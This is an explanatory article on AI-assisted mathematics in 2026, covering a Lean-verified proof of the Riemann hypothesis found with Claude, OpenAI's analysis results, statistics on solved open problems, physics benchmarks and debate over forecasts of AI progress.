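Anthropic already had Claude working on the hypothesis by August. Claude could not prove it, but in the attempt it used ideas from decades of earlier research to raise the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof found with Claude.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's description of the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov found a new way to limit how many solutions certain equations can have in finite number systems, where a relative of Riemann's hypothesis holds. He built a polynomial with a repeated root at every solution. A polynomial of degree 120 has at most 120 roots, counting each root as many times as it is repeated. If every solution is a tenfold root,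 there can be at most 12 solutions.

People detect repeated roots by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so Stepanov's method did not seem to apply to the ordinary primes. Alpöge had seen how two quite different ideas might combine in a simpler setting, and guided the work to a similar situation for the primes. This led Alpöge and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in the chain would do the job of one repetition of a root. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such surprises, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

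Alpöge therefore supplied the goal, the analogy and some of the direction, while Claude supplied most of the technical work and at least one idea that astonished a specialist. This account relies on the memory of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. Claude had failed in August, but more mathematics had appeared since then, so that failure doesn't show that Alpöge's guidance made the difference. Alpöge's timeline starts with a determinant argument that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Within six weeks, that AI result had been used in a much bigger one, although it was a person who noticed that it would be useful.

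### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel can check every inference. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, forty hours a week, would need almost 23 years to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker got through the whole proof in 28 minutes.

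The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted it in Mathlib beforehand.
- The files compile without errors, as dozens of people found.
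- The theorem at the end of the files is that same statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers accept the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and results. The files also prove the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, which matters for questions such as how evenly the primes are split among the final digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

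With a checker like this, an AI does not need good judgement to know whether a finished argument is valid. But Lean doesn't propose ideas. It accepts any correct inference, useful or not, so it doesn't show whether a step brings a proof closer. Nothing in Lean would suggest √X links instead of ten. Exact checking can explain how an AI avoids building on mistakes, but not how it found a promising route.

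### How new were the ideas?

In early December mathematicians were still working out how the proof works. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the proof that was about 220 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, and it passed Rubinstein's checks a day later. A week after that, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation but left out the crucial arithmetic bound.

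The parts of the proof that mathematicians understand are mostly known methods combined in a new way. Stepanov's method, theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds of the kind used in Iwasawa theory were all in the literature, and Claude had presumably read about them. Nobody had used a chain of lifts that gets longer as the primes get larger. The proof goes well beyond a routine extension of an earlier one, though as far as anyone can tell so far, it is not a new branch of mathematics. People had been looking for a proof for 167 years, and the specialists in each of these methods had missed this combination.

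### Waves and needles

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. A spherical wave that shrinks from a radius of one metre to one centimetre becomes 100 times as high. But it reaches that radius only in the last 1% of its journey, so its average height over time is much lower than its peak. The conjecture quantifies how much smoother a wave must be on average than at its worst moment, whatever shape it starts with.

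Mathematicians had known for years that a proof would settle two other central conjectures of analysis. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, is about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in each direction. This is related to the study of waves because a wave can be broken into pieces that travel along thin tubes, and the pieces pile up only where many tubes overlap. People settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025, and OpenAI's result settled it in every dimension. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published an ordinary proof, which the models found on 18 October, and a Lean version from the following day.

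The models started with the question, the reasons it mattered and several decades of partial results. Even so, the people who wrote those results had not yet been able to go from three dimensions to all dimensions.

### How many problems?

One or two famous successes could come from problems that happened to suit AI, so the totals are also useful. As of 6 October, OpenAI had released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems the model tried. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14.

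The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost per result was about eleven times higher, which is still much less than a mathematician's yearly salary. The person giving the instructions did not always need to be an expert. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) mentions open problems that AI agents solved for people with no formal mathematical training.

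One suspicion was that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples. An AI can search for one by trial and error, and a single case is enough. In July Alpöge and Claude had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested as a target, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture is about polynomial maps such as

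(x, y) → (x + y², y)

A determinant built from the map's derivatives measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. Here the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (x, y) → (x − y², y), undoes the first. The conjecture said that some polynomial map always undoes the original if the determinant is a constant other than zero. Refuting the conjecture takes only one counterexample, which others can check with algebra.

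Counterexamples are a minority of the AI results. They made up 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

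Counting mentions is a reasonable way to find problems that many people care about, but it may favour AI a little. A problem that papers often mention usually has a large literature, and a model can draw on all of it at once. However, a large literature also means that many people had tried and failed to solve the problem. The wave of results also includes some by people who had heavy help from AI, so the count of 32 does not measure what AI did alone.

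The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a cherry-picked example, because people had named it for decades as the problem to watch. Yudkowsky makes this point in Mowshowitz's post and adds that, a week before the solution came, forecasters still expected it in about 2035.

### Reasoning or recombination?

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, which the blog Proofs and Prompts collected in the days after OpenAI's October release, contains an example that supports both sides. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer found this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that otherwise had nothing in common. The model evidently learned the trick from people, but it also recognised two places where the trick would work, which is much more than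 repeating what it had read.

Someone who credits accumulated knowledge can say that a vast literature makes this possible, since a model can combine fields that no person has time to master. The Riemann proof fits this view well, because it draws on several specialities that few people know together. Someone who credits general ability can reply that almost all combinations of known ideas are worthless, and that choosing the right one and making it work over thousands of pages is what people usually mean by reasoning.

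Human mathematicians do much the same. Sauer repeats the common saying that they have only a few tricks, which they reuse. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s relied on a link that others had found between Fermat's equation and elliptic curves, and on a well-developed theory of Galois representations, but nobody concludes that he merely recombined the literature. His first version also had a serious gap, which took him about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help.

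Language models are trained on far more text than a person could read, though. Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would read about 1.3 billion words in 30 years. Llama 3.1, whose training run was far from the largest, was trained on the equivalent of about 12 trillion words, roughly 9,000 times as many. Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system learns, so by that definition a mathematician who found the same proof would deserve more credit than Claude. The amount of training text doesn't matter under Legg and Hutter's definition, which is based only on what a system can achieve.

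Mathematicians may also differ from AI in what they produce. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes up William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems alone. Bessis describes one of his own best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries were right, so most of the achievement lay in finding the right concepts. The zeta function and theta lifts are human concepts of this kind, and Claude started with both. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits OpenAI's papers with clever new ideas and expects mathematicians to use them in many ways once they understand them. If some of those ideas become concepts that people keep using, this difference will look much smaller.

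An experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than the finished proofs can. For example, developers could train a strong model without any papers on theta lifts and see whether it invented a substitute.

### Calculations and theories

Physics is a natural place to look next, because it uses much of the same mathematics but has no equivalent of Lean for its theories. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields such as fluid flow, particle physics and black holes. A typical one would have taken a world expert about a day or less without AI. Each agent, meaning a language model with tools for writing and running programs, tried the problems once with web search and once without:

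| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 cost less than $3 a problem. Several of its answers looked wrong at first but turned out to be right when the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

Many problems needed detailed formulas from research papers, and most models did about as well when they couldn't look them up. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. But memory alone was not enough. One problem asked models to adapt a published calculation for a five-dimensional universe to four dimensions. Gemini and GLM, with web access, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. To get it right, a model had to understand which parts of the method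 depended on the number of dimensions.

Even so, the researchers describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known techniques. Mercury's orbit shows how far that is from constructing a theory. According to general relativity, the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves forward on each orbit by an angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or 43 seconds of arc over the 415 orbits in a century, which matches the drift astronomers had been unable to explain. A student can do this calculation in a few minutes. Einstein first had to decide that gravity needed a new theory, find the theory, and realise that Mercury would test it,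 with no answer key for any of these steps.

GPT-6 failed to solve only one problem when it had web search, and no other model solved that problem either. Unlike the rest, it required working backwards from a curve to its equation, which is closer to guessing an explanation than to calculating a consequence. This result supports only limited conclusions, because there was only one such problem and its solution depended partly on a play on words in the question.

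*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, is meant to be closer to real research. It has 63 problems whose answer is a known result, and 43 that require working out what follows when the conditions of a published theory are changed. The second kind is a better test of extending a theory, but the examiner still decides what to change.

Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves. Their impression, which they did not back with measurements, is that agents have poor taste in problems and are slow to switch to an easier but equally interesting question when the first one proves too hard. The lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence of a lasting limit, since mathematics looked similar not long before. In mid-2025 the big news in AI mathematics was a gold medal in a contest for high-school students, and the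 Riemann hypothesis was settled 16 months later.

### Fields without a proof checker

People disagree about how much we can infer about other fields from AI's success in mathematics. On 13 November 2026, a week before the Riemann proof, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in the year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics.

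The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so rapidly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because an AI could know more than any expert in 2030 and still take another ten years to replace everyone who works with their hands. But they imply different views of how quickly AI will spread beyond its strongest subjects.

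Slow experiments are a good reason to expect a delay. If each of Beam's 100 million training attempts had been an F-1 engine test, at one a day, training would have taken more than 270,000 years. Developers can't train an AI on rocket engines, new drugs or economic policies the way they train it on proofs unless they have accurate simulators.

They may not need to, if skill in one field carries over to others. The physics results mildly support this, since agents did very well at calculations that no proof checker covers. But those problems had numerical answers, so developers could have trained the models on similar problems with automatic grading.

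AI research is harder to test than a proof but easier to test than a rocket engine. Researchers can usually tell within hours or days whether a change has improved a small model, though some changes that help small models do nothing for large ones. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better. Progress in mathematics therefore supports Patel's forecast about AI research more strongly than the one about every field. For the second forecast to come true, either AI researchers, human or artificial, must find a way to learn from far fewer tests, or a model must already have good judgement where tests are rare. Mathematics can't provide much evidence for either, because almost every result there is checked exactly.
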